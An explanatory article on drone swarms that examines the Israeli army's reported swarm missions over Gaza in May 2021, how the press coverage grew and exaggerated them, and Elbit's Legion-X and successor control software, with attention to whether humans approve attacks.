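# Israeli drone swarms in Gaza and Elbit's Legion-X

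## What is a drone swarm, and which decisions can it make by itself?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and coordinate their own actions on a shared task. Universities and military laboratories began flying small swarms in the 2010s, mostly to search or watch an area. In May 2021 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, used drone swarms over Gaza in what press reports called the first combat use of an AI-guided swarm. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, made the drones and has since sold software called Legion-X for controlling mixed groups of drones and ground robots. Israel's defence ministry funds and buys new military technology through its Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D, or MAFAT from its Hebrew initials).

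Coordinating with each other and attacking without a person's approval are separate abilities, and a group of drones can have either one alone. Discussions of drone swarms often confuse the two.

### Many drones and a swarm

The word "swarm" still had no official definition in July 2022. According to the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022), NATO's drone specialists had started drafting one but soon ran into difficulty because different communities understood the term differently.

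In The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar distinguished a swarm from a coordinated attack. Inbar's example of the latter was the attack on a Saudi Aramco oil facility, allegedly by Iran, with several drones and cruise missiles: "I would call that a coordinated attack by several drones." Planners can make many aircraft arrive together, but in a swarm the aircraft also communicate and adjust to one another in flight.

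In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a paper for a US Air Force research centre, Zachary Kallenborn (2020) defines a swarm more formally as drones that share an objective and change their behaviour on their own in response to communication with one another. They may fly side by side or miles apart. If people coordinate all the drones' actions, either live or by programming them in advance, Kallenborn calls them "drones en masse".

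Suppose six drones are searching six fields and one crashes. In a swarm with suitable software, the other five detect the loss and redraw their search areas. If the drones are flying en masse, an operator has to notice the gap and send a drone to cover it.

By this test, some of what newspapers call swarms are not swarms. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the more than 100 Iranian drones that flew towards Israel in June 2025, hours after Israeli air strikes on Iran. Strategists sometimes call this type of attack a rudimentary swarm, but each drone followed a route that its crew had loaded before launch, and none could change course in response to events. Light shows are harder to classify. The Times of Israel counts the hundreds of drones that Intel flew over Jerusalem in 2018 as a proper swarm, and Kallenborn uses a similar display at that year's Olympics as an example.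 Yet by Kallenborn's own definition, drones that only follow a choreography loaded beforehand are drones en masse. An onlooker cannot tell the difference, because it depends on how the software uses messages from other drones. For the same reason, film of military drones in formation does not prove that they are a swarm.

### Ways of controlling a swarm

Inbar described swarms with different levels of capability. At a lower level, an operator flies one drone and four others copy it. In other swarms, all the drones work as equals, or a few with more computing power command the rest. In a swarm of fifty, Inbar said, one of the "smarter ones" might send five drones to a certain street and five to another place. The operators set the mission but do not necessarily know or control in real time how the drones carry it out.

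Drones in a swarm can behave in an orderly way without a leader because each follows the same local rules. Scientific American traces the idea to a 1987 paper by the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds, who simulated a flock of birds using three rules: stay close to the others, avoid collisions, and match their speed.

In *Swarm Weapons* (2018), a monograph written at an army staff college, US Air Force major Sean Williams points out that drones under central control must stay within radio range of a base station, and that losing the station can cripple the whole group. If each drone talks only to its neighbours, the swarm can spread much further. Williams estimated that 100 drones could cover a hundred times as much ground this way, which is generous because neighbours within radio range of each other cover some of the same ground.

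A person controls a leaderless swarm by changing the rules its drones follow. In Williams's design, each drone is in one of six states, such as infiltrating, searching or attacking, and each state has its own rules. Williams compares the human to a commander who gives units tasks and rules of engagement but does not direct their every movement.

### From flying to firing

A mission to find and destroy something involves at least five decisions, and software can take over some of them without the others.

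The first decisions a swarm can make by itself are how to hold a course and avoid collisions. The next is how to divide the search area. Williams's simulated drones spread out by keeping their distance from each other, and when defences destroyed one, the rest drifted into the gap.

Automatic target recognition software then detects and classifies possible targets in the images by looking for telltale features. For a tank, Williams explains, these might be the track, the gun barrel and the turret. If a camouflage net leaves only the barrel showing, the software reports a low-confidence match, although a person might recognise the tank at once. Williams gives an accuracy of 80% for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that identified people and vehicles in drone video, and judges that too low for a lethal weapon without human control. The figure is from around 2017 and is no guide to current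 software.

Choosing a target is a further step, because recognising a truck does not establish whether it is lawful or worthwhile to attack. Software can separately assign weapons to targets before the final decision to fire. In US Air Force trials in 2021, four bombs dropped together communicated to determine which would hit which target, according to Scientific American.

A swarm built for searching may automate only the flying and the division of the search area, leaving people to choose targets and decide whether to attack. A Ukrainian system described in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* also automates part of the attack. It typically has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video, and can abort. The software uses each bomber's distance to the target, battery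 level and remaining bombs to determine when it acts, and the bombers keep attacking until the system registers the target as destroyed.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used nearly the reverse arrangement. Remote pilots flew 117 small drones. According to Scientific American, a drone that lost its signal could find and strike a bomber using onboard software trained on images of the aircraft. The drones did not need to coordinate with each other to attack without a pilot.

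Recognising targets and choosing them can overlap. If software picks out ten objects from thousands and a person approves three, the person makes the final choice, but only from the ten the software selected. Williams would have the drones send uncertain matches to the operator too, which catches more camouflaged vehicles but also produces more false alarms for the operator to reject.

### In, on and out of the loop

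Military writers use three phrases to describe the human role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated an example of control "on the loop". At the highest automation setting, the computer armed and fired each drone's weapon once preset conditions were met, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

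The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that a person supervises and can override. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, in a passage Williams quotes, as those that, once activated, engage only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It says a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when sensor data match a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target.

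Both definitions concern selecting targets and using force, so a weapon is not autonomous under either one just because it flies itself or divides a search area with other drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the mission plan assigned the targets before launch, so even at the 30-second setting the computer chose only when to fire. That looks semi-autonomous under the US definition, although the human was only on the loop for firing. The description "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless the decision it refers to is specified.

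### Why armies want swarms

*The Future Battlefield Is Here*, from the Israeli think tank JISS, lists mass, tempo and redundancy among the advantages of swarms. The drones are cheap and numerous, they act quickly, and the mission doesn't depend on any single one. For reconnaissance, a swarm can watch a wide area and send more sensors towards whatever one drone finds. Large numbers of drones can also wear down defences. Kallenborn's 2021 Defense One article, *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, cites a 2012 simulation at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which four of eight attacking drones hit a destroyer.

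Another reason for Israel is manpower. *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025) reports that when DDR&D gained a new AI and Autonomy Administration, officials hoped to reduce the manpower and money that the country's wars required. By then, Israel had drafted roughly 360,000 reservists since October 2023.

Because the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, an enemy can jam the links between them as well as the link to the operator, which is vulnerable in any remotely piloted aircraft. If the links between drones fail, Kallenborn (2022) writes in *InfoSwarms*, "the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful."

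### How many drones can one person manage?

A swarm saves personnel only if one operator can handle many drones. Kallenborn's Defense One article cites an unnamed 2008 study in which one operator could handle only four drones without significantly reducing mission effectiveness. This may be Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which matches the date and the number of drones, but its finding is more limited.

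Twelve people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air-defence targets. They worked through two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with thirteen. Everyone had four drones throughout, so the experiment could not show that five would be too many. It measured how long drones waited for human attention, and used the result to correct an existing formula for the most vehicles one person can control:

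capacity = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to correct it. If a drone can run for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage at most six drones (5 ÷ 1 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell added the time a drone spends waiting for the operator to the interaction time. If each drone also waits one minute, the limit falls to three and a half (5 ÷ 2 + 1).

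Including the measured delays lowered predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The largest delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. This averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a drone queuing behind another. More help from the software did not always improve results, because operators who received computer suggestions for smoothing their schedule fixated on it and lost track of the drones. These percentages are rough because only three people were tested at each level of automation.

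Other work shows that one person can sometimes manage more than four robots. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008) found that performance improved as operators went from four robots to eight, and worsened from eight to twelve. In later research for the US military's OFFSET programme, summarised in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots. That person's workload moved between normal and overload, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. One person can supervise more machines when the machines handle more of the flying and coordination themselves. When the operator has to approve attacks, the number of possible targets sent to them probably matters more than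 the number of drones in the air.

### The 800 and the 1,000

The simulation in Williams's *Swarm Weapons* was meant to test whether coordination adds fighting power, beyond reducing the number of operators needed. The program scattered 200 targets and 50 threats at random and gave the drones 120 minutes. Each drone had a 0.25 probability of destroying a target it attacked. In one run, 1,000 drones operated separately, using only their own sensors. In the other, 800 drones with the same sensors, range and weapons used Williams's swarm algorithm. These drones alerted nearby drones to threats, and when one found a possible target, it requested human confirmation. Once a human approved the target, the drone called in others nearby to attack, and any that weren't needed went back to searching.

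The 1,000 separate drones destroyed 94 targets, or 47%, just short of the 50% that Williams, citing US Army doctrine, took as the point where an enemy force stops functioning. The 800 drones in the swarm destroyed more in the same two hours, as The Times of Israel also reported. If each of the 1,000 separate drones had made one useful attack, the expected number of kills would have been 250, more than there were targets. Most of that potential was lost, presumably because defences destroyed some drones and others found nothing or attacked at the wrong time or place. Sharing information reduces such losses, which suggests why the swarm did better.

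This result comes from a model with no real drones or enemy jamming, so it is not combat evidence. Williams wrote the algorithm being tested and also set the kill probability and the number of threats.

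## What did the Israeli army do with drone swarms in Gaza in May 2021?

An IDF company flew groups of linked quadcopters over the Gaza Strip to find rocket launch sites, and other weapons then attacked the sites. The company's commander counted more than 30 of these flights during the 11 days of fighting that began on 10 May 2021. Most public information about the flights comes from that officer and a few reporters, who seldom named their sources.

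Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells by the end of the fighting, according to The Times of Israel. They had buried launchers in civilian areas, including school yards and home gardens. One Israeli drone photograph showed 14 underground launchpads in a single school yard. In the 2014 war, which lasted 50 days, Israel had sent in ground troops to find the launch sites, according to the military news site StrategyPage (2021). In 2021 the troops stayed on the Israeli side of the border, so the army had to find the launchers from a distance.

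### From a launch to a strike

Over southern Gaza, each quadcopter watched its own patch of ground. When a rocket or mortar was fired, armed aircraft or ground-based units attacked the launch site. The Times of Israel, which learned of this during the fighting, did not say how the launches were detected. A soldier may have seen them on the drones' video, software may have detected them in it, or another sensor may have given the first warning. Only detection by software would involve automatic target recognition on the drones' video.

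The armed groups had built some of their launchpads for repeated use, so attacking a pad after it fired could prevent later launches, though it couldn't stop the rocket already in the air. StrategyPage gives a different version, in which the swarms searched at night over neighbourhoods where many rockets had already been launched and caught crews bringing more up from underground. The company may have done both. The StrategyPage article is unsigned, though, and mixes reported facts with guesses.

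Tamir Eshel's article in Defense Update, a defence news site, gives the fullest account of the next steps. The drones' pictures went into Torch 750, a command network that runs on tablet computers and connects divisions and brigades to companies and platoons. Torch 750 compared the pictures with intelligence that the IDF and the Israel Security Agency already held, including intercepted communications. Other software looked for anomalies that might indicate a hidden target. The company's command post then assessed the targets and selected some to attack. After the strike, the drones checked the damage. Eshel wrote that the whole sequence took a few minutes.

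Much of the time saved probably came from a change in who could approve an attack. Eshel explained that a request for fire could take hours to pass up through the levels of command. Under the new arrangement, a company commander could order and approve an attack with the company's own weapons, or with supporting artillery, aircraft or ships. This implies that a person still approved each strike, although Eshel did not say so explicitly. That approval would be only a formality if the command post accepted nearly every target within seconds, but we don't know how long it spent on each target, how often it turned one down, or what it knew about civilians nearby.

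Reports differ on which weapons were used. Kallenborn's Defense One article lists mortars and ground-based missiles, while The Times of Israel mentions armed aircraft as well as ground units. Eshel also described Iron Sting, an Elbit mortar bomb guided by GPS and laser, as available to army companies of this kind. It had finished its acceptance tests only in March 2021, and Eshel did not report its use in May.

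### The company and its drones

The company belonged to the Paratroopers Brigade. It had been a support company armed with mortars until the army converted it into what Eshel called a "Seek-and-Destroy" company. Its methods came from the Ghost Unit, an experimental formation that develops new tactics for the IDF. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* places the commander in the Ghost Unit, but also says the company belonged to the Paratroopers Brigade. The Times of Israel and Eshel both describe a paratrooper company, which is more likely.

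The commander, whom the army allowed the press to identify only as Major "Mem", told the Israeli news site Walla about a year of preparation and exercises before the fighting. During it, the company worked with Elbit and other army units to improve the system. Mem treated Gaza as something of a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, a much stronger opponent.

The type of drone is less certain than many reports imply. StrategyPage noted that Israel had not named the model, but thought it was "probably" Thor, a military quadcopter that Elbit introduced in 2017. Eshel wrote that Elbit supplied the swarms and described Thor at length as one of the company's drones, but did not say that Thor flew these missions. Thor would suit the task because it can stay up for 75 minutes, works up to 10 kilometres from its operator and carries 3 kilograms, including a day and night camera. Gaza is about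 10 kilometres wide for most of its length, so a crew on the Israeli side could reach much of the territory.

The number of drones that flew together is also unclear. The Times of Israel wrote of "small flocks" and Kallenborn of a small number, while StrategyPage supposed that a few dozen flew at a time, in shifts, under one operator. None cites an army figure.

The number of flights is more certain. Mem told Walla that the company had flown more than 30 sorties, and Eshel had already reported over 30 missions that destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres beyond the border. The two counts are probably not independent, since Eshel's may also have come from the company or its superiors. If each sortie lasted as long as one full Thor battery charge, 30 sorties would total less than 38 hours of surveillance in an 11-day conflict, though flying in shifts would raise that total.

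That makes it hard to accept StrategyPage's view that the fighting ended within ten days largely because swarms helped find launch and storage sites so quickly. The armed groups still fired thousands of projectiles. *First "AI War"* (Dunhill, 2021), an article for the popular science site IFLScience, reports that Israel carried out some 1,500 strikes on Gaza in all, so dozens of targets would be a small part of that effort.

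The army was nonetheless pleased with the results. Eshel reported that its Ground Forces Command recommended converting every combat support company in the regular army to the same model within a year. But Gaza was an easy place to start. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel had full control of the airspace and apparently met little electronic warfare. The missions are therefore weak evidence of how the drones would perform if an enemy jammed the links between them.

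### How the story grew

The army kept the swarms classified during the fighting and later allowed the press to publish part of the story. Eshel's article, published on 13 June 2021, has an admiring tone ("stunning results"). It quotes nobody and names no sources, but its detail about the army's equipment and plans suggests that the army or the arms industry helped with it.

At least one date in Eshel's article is wrong. According to the article, the company went into action on 6 May, "as the fighting in the south erupted", and the conflict lasted 15 days. Human Rights Watch (2021) says hostilities began on 10 May and lasted eleven days, and Fox News dates the ceasefire to 21 May. Since 21 May is 15 days after 6 May, the mistaken start date may also explain the mistaken length. This doesn't discredit the rest of the article, and Mem's interview later supported the number of missions, but it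 is a reason not to rely on details that appear only there.

New Scientist reported the story to a general readership around 1 July as possibly the first use of a drone swarm in combat. It quoted Arthur Holland of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who thought the drones probably fell "quite far short of the large dynamic, intelligent swarms" that might one day transform warfare. Holland called them a step up in autonomy "if confirmed", so he did not yet regard the report as settled.

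Dunhill's article followed on 2 July and kept Holland's caution, but it treated two different uses of AI as one. Dunhill described the drones and the army's supercomputers as sifting data together to find places to attack. In The Times of Israel's account, one kind of software helped human analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchpads, while the drones separately watched for launches. Israeli Military Intelligence had called the whole campaign the "first AI war", a label that covered both uses. Dunhill also wrote that algorithms built by Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, produced targets that went to commanders, who ordered the strikes.

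By 5 July the Sun, a British tabloid, had run a headline saying the swarm hunted down Hamas "with NO human input". War News Updates' *In A World First Israel Used AI-Guided Swarm Of Combat Drones* (2021), a blog post, reproduces the headline and the opening lines, which credit only New Scientist. Dunhill and Fox News retold the same New Scientist report without making such a claim. The Sun may have confused drones that coordinate without a pilot for each one with drones that attack without anyone's approval.

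Fox News, also on 5 July, wrote more cautiously that Israel had "reportedly" used a swarm. But it added a US Air Force passage about striking at hundreds of points simultaneously, part of which The Jerusalem Post later repeated. The passage describes what swarms might do in theory and has no connection with the drones over Gaza.

On 7 July, Kallenborn responded in Defense One to the more dramatic accounts, writing that there was "no indication the swarm made autonomous decisions on who to kill". The published reports suggested a modest system in which drones coordinated their searches and sent information to an app, which processed it along with other intelligence. Kallenborn relied on these reports and had not examined the software, so could not determine what the drones could have done on another setting. Kallenborn's description agrees with Eshel's earlier account of a command post that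 assessed targets, and with everything Mem told Walla.

Judah Ari Gross's 10 July article in The Times of Israel drew on the Walla interview and added the newspaper's own information about drones watching separate patches of ground. Mem, a major, is the only person in the public record who took part in the missions and spoke about them. Mem was a serving officer describing a success, and the army decided what could be published.

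The most extreme version is in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* describes "fully autonomous" drones that identified and attacked targets without human intervention after launch, "resulting in numerous militant deaths". The summary is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it should not be reported as the OECD's official view. No account from 2021 supports the summary. Eshel reported how many targets were destroyed but not how many people died, and neither Mem nor Gross described drones attacking on their own. Someone who finds the entry while searching for AI incidents could easily mistake it for the result of an investigation.

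The many reports on the swarm draw on only a few sources. The Jerusalem Post, for instance, quotes Eshel at length, then Dunhill, and notes how widely others had quoted New Scientist. Apart from New Scientist's own sources, which the retellings do not identify, the substance comes from Eshel, Mem and what The Times of Israel learned during the fighting, and all three probably depended on the army for their information.

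### Did the swarm carry weapons?

Eshel described drones that work in groups to "gather intelligence, acquire targets, and deliver precision attacks", and credited the swarms with everything from finding the enemy to striking and checking the damage. Mem made the narrower claim that the swarms collected intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks on the targets". The Times of Israel also attributed the attack to "other" armed aircraft or units on the ground. Later in 2021, Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy that Israel used the swarm to strike dozens of targets together with other missiles and munitions. This could mean either that the swarm fired or that it guided the forces that did.

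Eshel and Mem may disagree partly about which drones count as part of the swarm. Eshel mentioned that some drones on the shared network are built for "kinetic effects", the military term for physical attack. Four unarmed quadcopters might find a launcher, for example, and a fifth drone flown by the same company might bomb it. Eshel could then fairly write that the swarm struck the target, and Mem could just as fairly say that the swarm helped another drone strike it.

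Mem's account deserves more weight on this point because Mem commanded the missions and, as an officer proud of the unit, had little reason to understate its drones' abilities unless secrecy required it. Most likely, the searching drones were unarmed and other drones, mortars or missiles made the attacks, but this is an inference from one translated sentence in a press interview.

### Was it a world first?

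Eshel called the company the first military unit to operate drone swarms in combat. Kallenborn agreed in Defense One and at the Modern War Institute, and the abstract of Kallenborn's later chapter in *Swarming Drones* describes Israel as the first state to do so. Tal Inbar, a drone expert interviewed by The Times of Israel, doubted that anyone could be sure. Inbar said only that it was "one of the first times that Israel, officially, is acknowledging it", but still considered it a significant milestone.

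Inbar's doubt is reasonable because armies do not announce everything they try. Israel kept these missions secret at first, and another country, or Israel itself, could have flown a swarm earlier without telling anyone. Calling these the first publicly known swarm missions is therefore much easier to defend than calling them the first ever.

The drones may also not have been a swarm in the strict sense, in which drones change their behaviour in response to one another. Kallenborn was confident that it was "a true drone swarm", though the same article says that "Not much is known about the event". The Times of Israel reported that the drones all communicated with each other, and Eshel that they worked together over a shared network. But the only behaviour anyone has described in detail is each drone watching its own patch, and an operator could have assigned the patches before take-off. No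 account from 2021 describes a quadcopter dropping out and the others moving to cover its ground, which would show that they were responding to one another.

Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites analysts who regard Ukraine's later swarms as the first known *routine* use in combat. That is compatible with Israel having been first to use one, and the article lists the 2021 Israeli swarm as an earlier reported case.

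### The effect on civilians

Nobody has publicly established whether attacks guided by the swarm killed or injured civilians. In *Gaza*, her 27 May statement as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Bachelet (2021) gave a verified figure of 242 Palestinians killed in Israeli strikes on Gaza, including 63 children. That total covers every kind of strike. The accounts of the swarm do not give both the date and place of any attack, so outside investigators cannot match them with their own records of who died where.

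Human Rights Watch investigated three Israeli strikes that killed 62 civilians, including a guided-missile strike near Beit Hanoun, in north-east Gaza, on the evening of 10 May. It also investigated the air strikes that destroyed four high-rise buildings in Gaza City between 11 and 15 May (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The Times of Israel reported that the swarms were looking for launchers over southern Gaza, so it seems unlikely that they were involved in the strikes on the towers or near Beit Hanoun. A photo caption in Dunhill's article suggests that AI "may" have guided a strike on 12 May, but the article offers no evidence about that strike.

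Wherever the swarms operated, civilians were at risk because the launchers they were looking for stood in gardens and school yards. Locating a launcher accurately could have spared neighbours by allowing a smaller or better-aimed weapon, but faster approval could also have left less time to notice civilians nearby. Investigators would need the list of targets, the drones' video and the command post's records to find out which happened, and the army has published none of them.

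## How does Legion-X work, and has it been used in Gaza?

Elbit launched Legion-X at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris in June 2022, about a year after the Gaza missions. Huw Williams (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Elbit live-streamed a demonstration from Israel using drones and ground vehicles.

StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (December 2022) dates the first use of Legion-X over Gaza to 2021. The name does not appear in the main accounts from 2021, so StrategyPage probably applied it to an earlier system. Legion-X may well have developed from that system, since Elbit supplied both, but it is unclear from the company's brochures how much the two have in common.

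### The two layers

Legion-X is a package of software and communications equipment that can run on many kinds of drone and ground robot. The software has a central layer for planning and another layer aboard each machine.

The central layer is autonomous management, or AM. An operator enters the mission type, its duration, the area to cover and where drones can take off and land. AM then recommends which machines to send and plots a route for each. According to Elbit Systems' 2022 brochure *Legion-X AM-PM*, the operator can change the plan by hand.

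Platform management (PM) runs on each drone or robot. It passes instructions to the machine's controls and exchanges information with the rest of the group. Elbit says PM can work "with or without constant connection" to AM. A drone that lost contact with the operator could presumably keep searching its part of the area, so losing the base station would not have to end the mission. That would avoid the main weakness Sean Williams's *Swarm Weapons* identified in centrally controlled swarms.

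A lost link matters more if the drone is armed, because the operator can no longer approve an attack. Elbit does not explain whether the drone would then return, wait, or act on an earlier approval.

Legion-X uses common robotics standards, including one that many commercial drones use for their flight controls. This helps customers add machines from other manufacturers. It also means that a photograph of a drone over Gaza cannot show whether it was running Legion-X.

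### Ten drones for one square kilometre

Elbit Systems' *Scan and Discover* brochure describes a kit that does much the same job as the paratroopers' drones did in May 2021. One person uses it to watch an area of 1 km by 1 km, up to 15 km from the take-off point. The kit's eight scanning drones and two targeting drones work in two shifts, so four scanning drones and one targeting drone are in the air at once. If the four scanning drones divide the area equally, each watches a 500 m by 500 m square.

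After the user marks the area, the software calculates search patterns and launches the drones. Automatic target recognition picks out possible targets and alerts the user. A targeting drone can then track an object and measure its position to a standard that Elbit calls "CAT 2", which in US military usage means an error of roughly 7 to 15 metres. The drone may also carry a laser to mark the target for a guided weapon. The kit contains no weapons, so another unit would have to make the attack, as probably happened in 2021.

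When a drone runs low on power, the software sends a replacement, which Elbit says keeps the watch "constant" and "uninterrupted". The company does not publish a calculation to support this, but the specifications of Thor, one of the four drone models it suggests for the kit, allow a rough check. In 2021 Defense Update gave Thor an endurance of 75 minutes and a top speed of 40 km/h. At that speed each kilometre of distance costs three minutes of flying, out and back:

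minutes on station = 75 − (3 × distance in km)

At a distance of 10 km, a Thor can stay over the area for 45 minutes, and so can its replacement. While the replacement is there, the first drone needs 30 minutes to fly home and return, which leaves 15 minutes to land, change the battery and take off. Two shifts are enough for continuous coverage if the crew can do all that in time.

At the advertised limit of 15 km, each drone spends 45 minutes on the round trip and has only 30 minutes over the area. Two shifts would leave the area unwatched for 15 minutes in every 75, even if the crew could change batteries instantly. Continuous cover with two shifts is impossible beyond 12.5 km. A third shift would close the gap at 15 km if turnaround took no more than 15 minutes.

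Real flights would probably do worse, because the calculation ignores wind, climbing and the need to keep some power in reserve. Thor's 10 km operating radius in 2021 would also have ruled out the 15 km mission. But the other models may fly faster or for longer, customers can buy more drones, and Thor has changed. Yaakov Lappin's December 2024 Janes report, *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, lists its maximum payload as 10 kg, up from 3 kg in 2021.

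The single user has five drones in the air, one more than each participant supervised in the 2008 operator study. Software handles the launches and replacements, so the user's main work is probably judging alerts from the cameras. How hard that is depends on the number of false alarms, which Elbit doesn't give. The brochure also describes the scanners as tracking "aerial objects", although their job is to search the ground. Elbit probably copied the phrase from the description of a kit for detecting enemy drones. Brochures like this are much better evidence of what Elbit was offering than of how well it worked.

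### Lanius and the decision to attack

Another Legion-X kit, described in Elbit Systems' *Urban Warfare* brochure, does carry weapons. It combines scanning and targeting drones with Rook, a six-wheeled ground robot that has a remotely controlled weapon. It also includes two larger drones that each carry three Lanius loitering munitions.

Lanius is a racing quadcopter, about 30 cm across, that attacks by exploding near its target. It weighs up to 1.25 kg, including a payload of 150 g, and can fly for seven minutes. At its top outdoor speed of 20 metres per second, it would cover 8.4 km before its battery ran out, but indoors it would have to fly much more slowly. A carrier drone can take it to a building, which saves its short flying time for use there.

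According to Elbit Systems' *LANIUS* data sheet, the drone can take off, navigate and scout without a pilot, mapping as it goes and looking for ways into a building. Elbit also claims that it can "identify combatants and non-combatants" inside, but gives no error rate and does not say what the software looks for. A camera may detect a rifle, but someone without a visible weapon could be a fighter or a resident, and Elbit does not explain in the data sheet how Lanius would tell them apart.

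Elbit insists that a person must approve any attack, according to Lappin's *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*, which also describes the company's promotional video. In one scene, a Lanius lands and waits for someone to come through a closed door, then flies at the person and explodes. The operator could approve the attack after seeing who is there, or before the door opens, which would mean approving an attack on whoever came out.

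Elbit Systems' *Legion-X*, an overview brochure from 2022, is similarly ambiguous. It lists "coordinated strike after human confirmation" as a key feature, but also advertises levels of autonomy "from remote control to fully autonomous capabilities". Both can be true if "fully autonomous" refers only to flying and searching, but Elbit doesn't specify this. The passage on protecting troops describes swarms that can "intercept" people and vehicles, with physical force as one option, and doesn't mention human approval. The general promise of human confirmation may cover this mission too.

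Elbit also does not make clear whether the software makes an unapproved attack impossible or whether approval is a setting that the customer can change. The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do once activated. If customers can switch off the approval step, Legion-X might meet that definition even when an army always leaves it on.

As its products have changed, Elbit has continued to say that people must be involved in attacks. According to its *LANIUS-X* page, the successor to Lanius requires a person in the loop for both operation and attack. The page describes a drone that a soldier flies with goggles and a tablet, and it no longer mentions telling combatants from non-combatants. In September 2026, Elbit officials told The Jerusalem Post that people must sign off on targeting decisions. They said fewer people might check an attack where few civilians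 were known to be present, and more would analyse one that put many civilians at risk.

### From Legion-X to Dominion-X

Journalists saw Legion-X control real drones and vehicles at a demonstration Elbit held in a field in central Israel on 10 July 2023. Thor drones took off from containers while two Rook vehicles moved forward. Breaking Defense's *Legion-X* describes the drones following a vehicle and then a person on foot, and one drone dropping a non-lethal munition near that person to represent an attack. Other drones dropped fist-sized sensors that looked like rocks or moss. All the machines sent video and their positions to a screen at an observation post.

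Elbit chose the site and the targets, and nobody was trying to jam the signals. The report does not describe a drone failing and the others covering its area. Elbit said its drones could hover over an area and detect launches, such as mortar launches. The drones over Gaza in 2021 did something similar, but Elbit's statement doesn't show whether software or soldiers spotted the launches then.

Elbit Systems (2025) introduced Dominion-X on 18 February 2025 as a "next-generation" operating system that drew on "lessons learned from the battlefield". The Dominion-X product page from Elbit Systems describes the same AM and PM layers as Legion-X and repeats whole paragraphs of the Legion-X brochure with the name changed. Dominion-X may contain much new code, but the public description does not show it.

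Elbit now sells Dominion-X through FUSE, a unit that combines at least four of its earlier operations. In May 2026, FUSE finished buying Bluewhite, an Israeli company that makes kits for turning ordinary vehicles into driverless ones (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2026). FUSE presented its products on 9 September. CTech's *Elbit unveils FUSE to coordinate swarms of autonomous systems on the battlefield* describes its "One2Many" approach, in which a central system coordinates a group of machines so that operators don't control each one separately. The advertised features now include "homing", which generally means a drone steers itself towards a target.

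FUSE's stated aim is for a few soldiers to direct dozens or even hundreds of machines. The Jerusalem Post visited its main facility and saw technicians assembling drones, with many finished ones on the shelves, but did not report seeing a swarm fly. *Elbit Systems’ FUSE introduces military-grade autonomous systems built for scale* (2026), a press release in EDR Magazine, claims more than a million operational flight hours across all the technologies and systems in the portfolio. That total would include any hours in which one soldier flew one drone, so it doesn't show how often the drones have worked as a swarm.

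### The evidence from Gaza since October 2023

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the unit, date or place of any Legion-X swarm mission in Gaza after the war began in October 2023. The indirect evidence varies considerably in quality.

Elbit's labels are the weakest evidence that Legion-X has been used in Gaza. The company already called it "battle-tested" and "in operational use worldwide" in the 2022 brochure, before this war. The claim might refer to the 2021 missions, but Elbit gives no details. It also describes Lanius-X as "combat-proven" without giving a place or date. A photo caption in Australian Aviation's *Just another piece of kit?*, an opinion article on the Gaza war, states that Israel "is using the Legion-X drone". The caption gives no source or mission and wrongly describes the software as an aircraft.

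An Israeli government order is better evidence. On 3 December 2024, DDR&D announced contracts with Elbit worth about $40 million. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024) lists intelligence drones "capable of operating within Seek & Strike swarms", attack drones for combat forces and small strike drones for urban missions. The small strike drones would fit Lanius, but the ministry named no models. Lappin judged that the order "likely includes" drones that use Legion-X.

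So the army wanted drones that could work in swarms and was paying Elbit for them. But the announcement describes equipment that Elbit "will supply", and a drone that can join a swarm can also fly alone.

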